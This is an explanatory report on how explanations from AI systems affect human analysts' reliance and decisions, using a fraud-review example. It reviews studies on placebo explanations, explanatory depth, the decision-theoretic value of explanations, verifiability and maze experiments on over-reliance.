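# Explanations from AI systems to human analysts: what makes them helpful

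## What an explanation is supposed to do for an analyst

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Its users include fraud reviewers, clinicians, security and intelligence analysts, and model auditors. In this report, an analyst is anyone who makes a judgement or decision about a case with an AI system's output in front of them. An explanation is anything on the screen, beyond the system's answer and its confidence, that is presented as a reason for that answer. Designers hope that seeing reasons will help analysts better judge when to follow the system and when to overrule it.

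### One flagged payment

Suppose a bank's model flags a €1,840 payment from a customer's card to an electronics shop, made at two in the morning from a phone the bank has no record of. A fraud reviewer can block the payment or let it through. The screen shows the model's answer (fraud) and its confidence (87%), but neither explains why the model flagged the payment. The confidence estimates how likely the answer is to be right, which is useful if the bank has calibrated the model well.

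The bank could add grounds in several forms. One is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Many systems compute it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. If the model gives the average payment a fraud score of 2% and this one 87%, the Shapley values divide up the 85-point difference, perhaps giving 40 points to the unfamiliar phone, 25 to the type of shop, 15 to the hour and 5 to the amount. The points always add up to the difference, but Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, warn that the values hide much of the model's complexity, in particular the way inputs interact. An unfamiliar phone might count heavily at two in the morning and hardly at all at noon, but the reviewer sees only the figure for this payment.

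A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the model to answer differently. For example, the model would have passed the payment if it had come from the customer's usual phone. An explanation by similar cases shows past payments that resemble the new one, along with their outcomes, such as five close matches of which four turned out to be fraud. A written rationale, usually from a language model, gives the reasons in ordinary prose. Sarkar (2024) objects to calling such prose an explanation because it does not describe the process that led to the output, and proposes the word "exoplanation" instead. This objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. Sarkar still sees the prose as useful for prompting critical thinking. In an explanation dialogue, the reviewer can ask questions over several turns, such as whether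 the customer has bought from the shop before and whether the flag would stand if the phone were simply a new one.

The reviewer wants any of these only to decide about this payment. A trainee at the bank may instead read a month's worth of explanations to learn how the model behaves, and notice that it flags too many payments in the weeks after a popular phone goes on sale. The engineers who maintain the model look for faults in it, such as a heavy weight on the customer's postcode. If the customer complains, somebody has to account for the decision. Chromik and colleagues also mention that people who work with a model's predictions without having built it may have to answer for their decisions, so they use explanations to assure themselves that the model deserves trust.

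A display that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. The complaints department needs an accurate record of the model's grounds, while the reviewer needs something to check against the account history in a couple of minutes, which an accurate list of weights may not provide. Even technically skilled users can miss faults. Chromik and colleagues cite an observation by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to uncover problems in the data or the model. What follows is mainly about deciding the case, and it covers the other purposes where there is evidence on them.

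### Informing and reassuring

An explanation informs if it helps the analyst tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It reassures if it raises the analyst's confidence or agreement whether or not the answer is right. Both are effects on the analyst, so experiments can measure them.

The experiment has to measure reliance and trust separately, because a reviewer with a long queue may distrust the model and follow it anyway. Reliance is following the AI's answer, which researchers can observe. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

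The basic test compares two groups. One sees the AI's answer without an explanation (the recommendation-only condition) and the other sees the same answer with the explanation added. The experimenter then counts how often people follow the AI, separately for the cases where it was right and the cases where it was wrong. An informing explanation widens the gap between those two rates. A purely reassuring one lifts both. Here are invented figures for 100 flagged payments, on 80 of which the model is right:

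| | Follows the AI when it is right (80 payments) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 payments) | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| With an informing explanation | 68 (85%) | 8 (40%) | 80 |
| With a reassuring explanation | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 81 |

The reassuring explanation leads to a slightly higher share of correct decisions, but it leaves the reviewers no better at telling good flags from bad ones. The gap between their rates of following right and wrong answers is still 20 points. Accuracy rises because the model is usually right, so following it more often helps. If an explanation raises the rate of following by the same amount *s* on right and wrong answers, and the model is right with probability *p*, accuracy changes by *sp* − *s*(1 − *p*), which is *s*(2*p* − 1). With *s* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.8, the gain is 9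 points. If fraudsters change their methods and the model's accuracy drops to one half, the gain is zero, and below one half the explanation lowers accuracy. The informing explanation would still add 12.5 points at one half if the reviewers kept to the same rates. A rise in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation informed anyone.

Explanations can also lower people's confidence in a system whether or not it is right. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations made more or less sense to humans. Participants who saw the weaker explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They judged the classifier by how sensible its explanations looked, as people also do when explanations reassure them regardless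 of accuracy.

### Empty reasons at the photocopier

The idea that a reason can persuade people without containing any information goes back to an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked 120 adults who were about to use a library copying machine at the City University of New York to let the experimenter go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which adds nothing because everybody at a copier has to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

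For small favours, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. For large favours, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%, but the real reason's advantage was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script in which they comply if a request comes with a reason, and that they consider what the reason says only when complying takes some effort.

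The experiment is limited evidence because it was small and had weaknesses in its design. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small favour, so the jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the small and large favours and found a difference of 12.5 percentage points between the empty reason and no reason, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but not large ones depends on a contrast of 33 points with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses, and the size of a favour depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought.

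Later attempts to repeat the result had conflicting outcomes. In one copier study, Folkes (1985, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*) found that people complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. Two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the 1978 result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one popular books took from the experiment.

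Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. It supported Langer's finding. Compared with no reason, the empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and the real reason by 0.69, though the researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications gave effects between 0.15 and 0.43 for small requests. Heino and colleagues then ran a trial in which 280 Finnish vocational students received text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. The half whose messages included a "because" clause wore the monitor no longer than the others. The trial was large enough to make an effect beyond about 0.3 standard deviations unlikely. So an empty reason probably raises compliance sometimes, when complying takes little effort, but nobody has established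 exactly when.

It is hard to know which of the two favours a fraud reviewer's situation resembles. Agreeing with the model may take only one click, so it may be as small a favour as letting someone with five pages go first. But wrongly blocking a payment has consequences, and a professional has reason to read what is on the screen.

### Empty reasons in software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to an app. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition adviser to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and likes salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no relevant information, such as that the app needed the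 mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations, with some detail about the calculation and a figure for the system's certainty.

On the questionnaire, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine people given placebo explanations and all ten given real ones. Eight people in the placebo group felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations, although the placebo group had learned nothing about it. People given either kind of explanation also relied on the recommendations more. Four in each of those groups chose the salad, while nobody without an explanation did.

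Eiband and colleagues stress how small the groups were, and a split of none against four in groups of ten turns up by chance about one time in eleven. The placebo text also promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who picked the salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation. Those who picked it in the real-explanation group cited the system's high certainty, which could have been shown without any explanation. Because the task had no right answer, the study measured trust and agreement and could not have detected whether the explanations informed users. Its most useful contribution is probably the proposal to compare a real explanation with a placebo as well as with no explanation, so that any difference from the placebo reflects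 the content. Trials with professional analysts can use the same design.

People do not always go along with a hollow explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked participants to judge whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser after giving them an AI's prediction. Some also saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the model worked. Fewer of those people followed the AI, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. Unlike a placebo, a bogus explanation makes a definite claim about the case, which may give people something to disagree with, particularly on a subject like pop music, where most people have opinions.

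### The feeling of having understood

The placebo group's sense of having understood the app resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. The ratings fell. Later researchers estimated the drop at about half a standard deviation, based on two of the original studies. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

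Trying to explain something lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, and this is not just because people tend to give lower ratings the second time. Two of three preregistered experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) allowed for that tendency by adding a group that explained nothing, and trying to explain still lowered the ratings. Ratings fell for unrelated things too. After struggling to explain a zip, people also claimed to know less about how snow forms, so some of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence and not the discovery of a particular gap. Expertise offers less protection against overconfidence than one might expect. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but judged everyday topics more accurately.

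Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people reading feature attributions. Their participants, 40 in a moderated study and 107 crowd workers in an unmoderated one, played private lenders on a loan platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail about the applicant had contributed to the prediction. Participants rated their understanding of the model's behaviour lower after the researchers examined it.

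One cause, Chromik and colleagues suggest, is that people who can name a system's parts mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. The fraud reviewer could make the same mistake. After thirty flagged payments with "unfamiliar phone" at the top of the list, the reviewer can easily feel they know how the model treats phones, but predicting its score for a payment from an unfamiliar phone at noon in a supermarket is harder. The participants in the loan study were lay people, and professional lenders might have been more careful. People can also understand more without feeling that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes a case in which explanations of a transparent model improved participants' demonstrated understanding but did not significantly change how much they felt they understood.

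## Estimating how much an explanation could add to a decision

Before designing a display, a bank can estimate how much its reviewers' decisions would improve if they fully used the information on their screens. An explanation that only helps them read that information cannot improve their decisions by more than this amount. The estimate requires past cases with known outcomes and a precise statement of the decision. If the estimate is small, there is little reason to build the explanation, and the bank would learn little from a trial in which it failed.

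### Stating the decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take their method from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. They begin by writing down everything that defines the decision. Suppose the fraud reviewer now works through a queue that mixes flagged payments with unflagged ones. The specification would be:

- the possible actions, here approving or blocking the payment
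- the unknown state of the world, here whether the payment is fraudulent
- a payoff for every combination of action and state, for example 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one
- the prior, meaning how common each state is before anyone looks at the case, here 15% fraud
- the signal, meaning everything the reviewer sees before acting, such as the account history, the model's answer and any explanation

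Choosing the payoffs usually takes the most thought. In a medical example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman give a physician 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for not doing a biopsy. If that amount is 0.5, the physician should do the biopsy only when disease is more likely than not. If it is 0.2, any chance of disease above 20% is enough.

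Without such a specification, people can agree on a task and still mean different things by it. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman gives the example of detecting whether a model's training data were toxic. The difficulty of this task depends on what the auditor sees, how answers are scored and how often models are trained on toxic data.

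Participants in an experiment need enough information to work out the best decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased decisions by people using AI. Only 10 gave participants this information in at least one condition. Without it, a reviewer who believes that missing fraud is worse than blocking a legitimate payment will block more payments, and will look biased to a researcher who counts both errors equally.

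### How much the data could give

Take 1,000 payments from the queue, 150 of them fraudulent. Someone who had to treat all payments alike would do best to approve everything, and would be right 850 times. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call this the rational baseline. With *u*(*a*, *s*) as the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, it is

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] = 0.85

Now suppose the account data split the payments into two groups. One has 100 payments, of which 80 are fraudulent. The other has 900, of which 70 are fraudulent, or about 7.8%. Someone who knew these rates would block the first group and approve the second, and would be right 80 + 830 = 910 times. Nobody who sees only these data can do better on average. This figure is the rational benchmark. To calculate it, one finds the best action for each possible content *x* of the data *X* and averages the resulting payoffs over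 all cases:

*R*(*X*) = E over *x* of [max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *X* = *x*]] = 0.91

The difference, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), is the theoretic value of explanation, here 6 points. Despite the name, it is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision and the data. Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider this an advantage, because the first step is to establish whether telling cases apart matters for the decision. They advise comparing the value with the baseline but give no cut-off. In their medical example, which uses hospital records and chest X-rays, the value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. In the fraud example it is only 7% of the baseline.

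The reviewers already capture some of those 6 points. Suppose the bank's records show that, with the model's answer on the screen but no explanation, they block 50 of the 1,000 payments and that 40 of the 50 are fraudulent. They also approve 840 good payments, which makes 880 correct decisions. Someone who saw only the reviewers' decisions, and used them as well as possible, would simply copy them and reach 88%. If the decisions contain nothing that is missing from the data, someone with both would reach 91%. The human-complementary value is the difference, with *A* standing for the analysts' decisions:

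*R*(*A* and *X*) − *R*(*A*) = 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03

These 3 points come from the 50 high-risk payments that the reviewers let through. Blocking them would stop another 40 frauds and inconvenience 10 honest customers.

*R*(*A*) measures the information in people's decisions, which can differ from their accuracy. If a reviewer always chose the wrong action, an ideal user of those decisions would reverse each one and always be right. The complementary value would then be zero even though the reviewer badly needs help, so the bank should also look at raw accuracy.

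Much of the theoretic value can disappear at this step. In a house-price example from an earlier version of the paper, knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material could reduce the error of an ideal estimate by 24.2 percentage points. Once the ideal estimator also knew what people had guessed, these details reduced the error by only 9 points, because the guesses already reflected most of what the details showed.

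In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the complementary value from records by training two statistical models. One predicts the state from people's decisions alone, and the other from the decisions and the data. For each case, the researchers take the action that looks best under each prediction. The estimate is the average difference in payoff between the two actions. The models have to be well calibrated, and the researchers should test them on cases they did not use for fitting.

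The same approach can show how much of an AI's information people leave unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. People's unaided judgements contained about 15% of the value of all the available information, while the AI's predictions contained about 65%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

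The third quantity, the behavioural value, is the average payoff with the explanation minus the average payoff without it under otherwise identical conditions. Measuring it requires a trial with real analysts. If the reviewers' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, the explanation would have added one of the three available percentage points.

The behavioural value can be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value if people start below the baseline. Reviewers who block so many good payments that they are right only 80% of the time would gain 9 percentage points by reaching 89%. But the bank could achieve 5 of those points by telling them to approve everything,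 so the baseline is worth calculating before the trial.

### Why an ideal reasoner would ignore the explanation

One result in the framework seems at first to make explanations pointless. If an explanation *Z* depends only on the case's data *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, it adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ* and *Z*) = *R*(*X* and *Ŷ*)

Anyone who knows the data and the prediction could in principle work out the explanation, so reading it does not change the probability of fraud, the best action or that action's expected payoff. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot make it more valuable for any decision. By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

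Unlike any fraud reviewer, this reasoner knows the exact fraud rate for every combination of phone, shop, hour and amount, so it needs neither a model nor an explanation. The result applies to feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and, if the language model works only from the case data, written rationales. It does not apply to a display that adds new facts, such as a shop's fraud record from a database the reviewer cannot open, because those facts can raise the ceiling.

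Offering someone an ordinary explanation assumes that they use the data imperfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this can happen. Some people take in the data inaccurately. A reviewer with two minutes and three pages of account history will miss things, and an attribution that lists the unfamiliar phone first draws attention to it and saves effort. Others have the facts but choose carelessly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether the model is right about this case. If the model relies heavily on the type of shop, a reviewer who knows that this shop's customers often buy at night has a reason to doubt the flag.

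Both routes require the analyst to already know something about the subject. Someone who knows nothing about either payments or the model cannot judge the weights, and can benefit only if the display directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the AI is right. Some researchers go further and argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that people in the field often do not count uncertainty estimates as explanations.

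Designers can also calculate how well someone would do with the explanation but without the data. Guo, Ustun and Hullman did this for four kinds of explanation of a model that looks for heart problems in chest X-rays. Two were feature attributions, from the methods SHAP (which uses Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case). The third showed the most similar past case with the same prediction, and the fourth showed the most similar past case with a different prediction. The similar cases were worth more than the attributions, but all four explanations were worth far less than the data. The researchers warn that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are to people who also have the data.

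Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the idea of directing attention in a trial with 421 people recruited online. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers relabeled two of the six details about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six details, and another used only the four undisguised ones. Both AIs' estimates were off by a little over 14% on average.

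Some participants also saw a SHAP value in dollars for each detail. Others saw the same values with highlights on the details that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses. With the AI that used all six details, the average error fell by 6.0 percentage points for people who saw no explanation, 5.9 for those who saw plain SHAP values and 6.9 for those who saw the highlights. Plain SHAP values therefore didn't help people who already had the AI's estimate, but adding the highlights reduced the error by about one more point. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they had hidden the information that the highlights pointed to.

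### Two earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their measures to two well-known experiments with opposite results. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), explanations seemed to help a lot. Participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones that crowdworkers were paid to write. The reviews came from a set that was half genuine and half deceptive. The AI was a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each version of the screen was shown to 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers.

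| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap shading the ten words with most weight | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The task left plenty of room for improvement. Guessing is right 50% of the time and copying the AI is right 87% of the time, so the theoretic value is at least 37 points. People who saw only the AI's answer were 25 points less accurate than the AI. In the reanalysis, heatmaps had a behavioural value of 0.10 and examples had 0.08. But a placebo explanation, a heatmap that shaded ten words at random, had a value of 0.07, so most of the benefit of heatmaps did not depend on what they showed.

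The rest of the benefit may not have depended on it either. People followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. When an AI is right 87% of the time, every extra point of indiscriminate agreement adds 0.74 points of accuracy, so 5.3 points would add about 4, which is more than the real heatmap's advantage of about 3. Lai and Tan think the extra agreement suggests that the shaded words had more than a placebo effect. They may be right, since the heatmap also helped slightly when the researchers hid the AI's answer. One participant had noticed in the training examples that the word "my" was common in deceptive reviews. But when people saw the answer with the real heatmap, they did not follow right answers significantly more often than wrong ones, though they did with the random heatmap. A single sentence about the AI's accuracy also helped at least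 as much as any of the explanations.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set up a harder test. About 100 crowdworkers in each condition judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, about as often as people working alone. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for getting more than 90% correct, which they could not do by copying the AI. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, so the explanations had to add something to that.

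The explanations added almost nothing. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer. Highlighting evidence for both answers did no better, nor did phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. Written reasons also made no significant difference in a test with 20 questions from the US law school admission exam. The reanalysis of the sentiment task gives behavioural values of about zero.

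The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, highlights or reasons that supported only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

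Differences between the two experiments probably account for much of the contrast. Lai and Tan's participants were barely better than chance and at first had no idea how good the AI was, so anything that made them agree with it raised their scores. On the beer reviews, people who were right 89% of the time must already have agreed with most of the AI's right answers, and agreeing with it more could lead them to wrong answers on some of the eight reviews it got wrong. They were still 11 points short of a perfect score on reviews that the researchers had chosen for being unambiguous, so the text still contained information that the highlights did not help them find.

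### An audit without human auditors

In the third demonstration, auditors want to know whether a language model was trained on toxic data. The explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable pattern. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones, then picked one at random to continue each test comment. The auditor saw the comment and its continuation, either alone or with descriptions of the one to five most important features, and had to decide whether the model was toxic.

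A language model, Qwen3-14B, was used in place of human auditors, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. The experiment therefore shows how to carry out the calculations, but it is not evidence that the features help people. A simulation like this might still help a team drop weak designs before paying for a trial.

The comparison is also imperfect. Only the prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst, so a difference in its answers may not come from the features. Neither prompt included the base rate or the scoring rule, although Hullman considers both essential when the participants are people.

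The result about ideal reasoners may also not apply to an audit. It assumes that anyone with the input and the output could reconstruct the explanation. If the features come from inside the audited model, they depend on which model it is, which is what the auditor wants to find out. The internal features might reveal this when a harmless-looking continuation does not. The explanation would then add new information, and the ceiling calculated from inputs and outputs would be too low.

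### Private knowledge, unclear payoffs and missing answers

A reviewer who phones the customer learns something not in the data and may do better than the supposed ceiling of 91%. Guo, Wu and colleagues assume that any information people use eventually shows up in their decisions, so the bank can add reviewers' past decisions to the data and see whether the ceiling rises. When the researchers applied this method to chest X-rays, they found that radiologists' reports contained useful information missing from the predictions of all five AI models they tried.

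Records of past decisions do not reflect knowledge that people had but did not use, so estimates based on them omit the benefit of explanations that remind people of what they know. For example, a reviewer may not remember that a customer mentioned buying a new phone until the explanation names the phone. A low estimate is therefore a weaker reason to drop an explanation when the analysts know a lot that the system does not.

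The estimate also depends on the payoffs. Counting correct decisions treats a missed fraud and a blocked honest payment as equally bad. If a missed fraud instead costs ten times as much as a blocked honest payment, the best rule without data is to block everything. The data are still useful in that case because they show which 900 payments are safe enough to approve. If a missed fraud costs twenty times as much, even those 900 are too risky, so the data change no decision and the theoretic value is zero.

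If nobody can settle the payoffs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for many thresholds and taking the lowest result. Each threshold is the probability of fraud at which the reviewer should start blocking. In the fraud example, the lowest result would be zero, because the data is useless at any threshold below 7.8% or above 80%. So a bank would have to limit the range to thresholds it might really use.

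Text and images cause a statistical problem. No two hotel reviews are identical, so a naive calculation lets the ideal reasoner reach 100% by memorising the answer to each one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that performance holds up on cases not used for fitting. But grouping discards details that a person reading the full text could use. They conclude that a trial should show people the grouped information as well, though it is hard to see how to do this with hotel reviews. In both of the experiments they reanalysed, people had read the full text, so participants could in principle have exceeded any ceiling calculated from grouped reviews.

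All of these measures need cases with a known right answer. A bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent, so its records are least complete for the payments that looked most suspicious. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn the truth about a case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that their approach is poorly suited to some decisions, such as choosing a start-up that might transform its market, where past cases are a poor guide. An organisation can ask a panel of experts to supply the missing answers, but the estimate then measures how much an explanation could increase analysts' agreement with the panel, including where the panel is wrong.

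## Choosing content the analyst can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. An answer is verifiable if checking it with the explanation takes less effort than solving the case unaided, and the more effort the explanation saves, the more verifiable the answer is.

### A path, a quotation and a list of weights

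In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer has to trust it or search the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Following the line takes time in proportion to its length, while a search may mean trying every dead end. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking one is quick.

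A quoted passage can work in the same way. Suppose an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the biography can verify the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a line praising the special effects, while the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted line is genuine and relevant, but the reader can't tell whether the answer is right without reading the rest. Highlighting a passage can therefore help readers verify answers in some tasks but not in others.

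A list of feature weights usually gives the analyst little to check. The fraud reviewer can confirm that the phone is new to the account, but not that a new phone deserves 40 points or that the payment is fraudulent. Weights can look sensible when the AI is wrong and odd when it is right, so a reviewer who notices something odd still has to work out the case from scratch. Fok and Weld accept that weights sometimes expose a blatant fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung, but they think this is rare.

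Verification can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the case alone when it is not. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly still raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. An AI that was right 80% of the time would raise it to 96%. Both are cases of synergy, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. The formula assumes that the AI's errors do not tend to fall on the cases people find hardest, but they often do.

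Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments and judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not allow verification. There was no synergy in 21 of these, and in the other three it also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. All five tasks with verifiable explanations produced synergy. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published. The five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, also had definite answers, unlike predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

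Even with a maze, an analyst can easily check only whether the AI's proposed path works. If the path crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning failed, but another route may still exist. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which exit has the shortest route. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but that drawing only one route would not. Nobody could quickly confirm that each route was the shortest, though, so the analyst would still have to trust the AI on that point.

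### Helping without revealing the answer

Guo, Ustun and Hullman think this account is too narrow. They argue that verifiability matches usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the state of the world, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. An explanation that reveals little about the state can still help people make better use of what they know, for example by showing that the model is unreliable.

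Suppose the screen shows that the model's training data included only six payments to this shop. This gives the reviewer a reason to weigh their own knowledge of the shop more heavily than the model's 87%, although they cannot use it to check whether the payment is fraudulent. The bank can test such warnings by checking its records to see whether the model is wrong more often on payments that carry them.

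The objection correctly shows that explanations can help in ways other than verification. It does not show how often they do, and Fok and Weld's survey suggests that such help has been rare in experiments. A warning is also useful only if the analyst has something better to rely on, as when a fraud reviewer can phone the customer.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how much it matters that checking is easy in five experiments with 731 people. They treat over-reliance as a choice, which people may make without noticing. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. In a simple version of this choice, the person thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*, a correct answer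 is worth *V*, and checking takes effort *c* and always leads to the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile if *qV* > *c*.

An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lowers *c* enough to change the choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed because they didn't lower it enough. For instance, reading an AI's written argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

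Each maze in the experiments had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. The basic explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit the AI had picked. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants learned whether they were right during training but not during the test.

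The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got larger. The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, though the researchers had predicted one at 25 × 25. In 50 × 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

In the second experiment, some participants saw the path as a list of moves ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a line on the maze, which made the explanation harder to read. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. They did no better than people without any explanation, even though the list contained the same information as the line. Likewise, a reviewer with a link to a 400-line device log has the material to check but may never use it.

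The third experiment made the AI's errors more obvious. In one version the path stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing the wall. The 15 people who saw the blue paths never accepted a wrong answer, but the group was small and each person faced only three wrong answers. A real system that could detect where its path crossed the wall could also have rejected the path, so the result suggests mainly that people will overrule an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

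The fourth experiment varied *V*. Its 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. For someone who expected the AI to be wrong one time in five, checking a maze was worth a fifth of a cent at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, and the highlighted path again reduced over-reliance. The last experiment, with 76 people, adapted a method for putting a price on mental effort. People valued explanations more when they were easier to read and when the mazes were harder.

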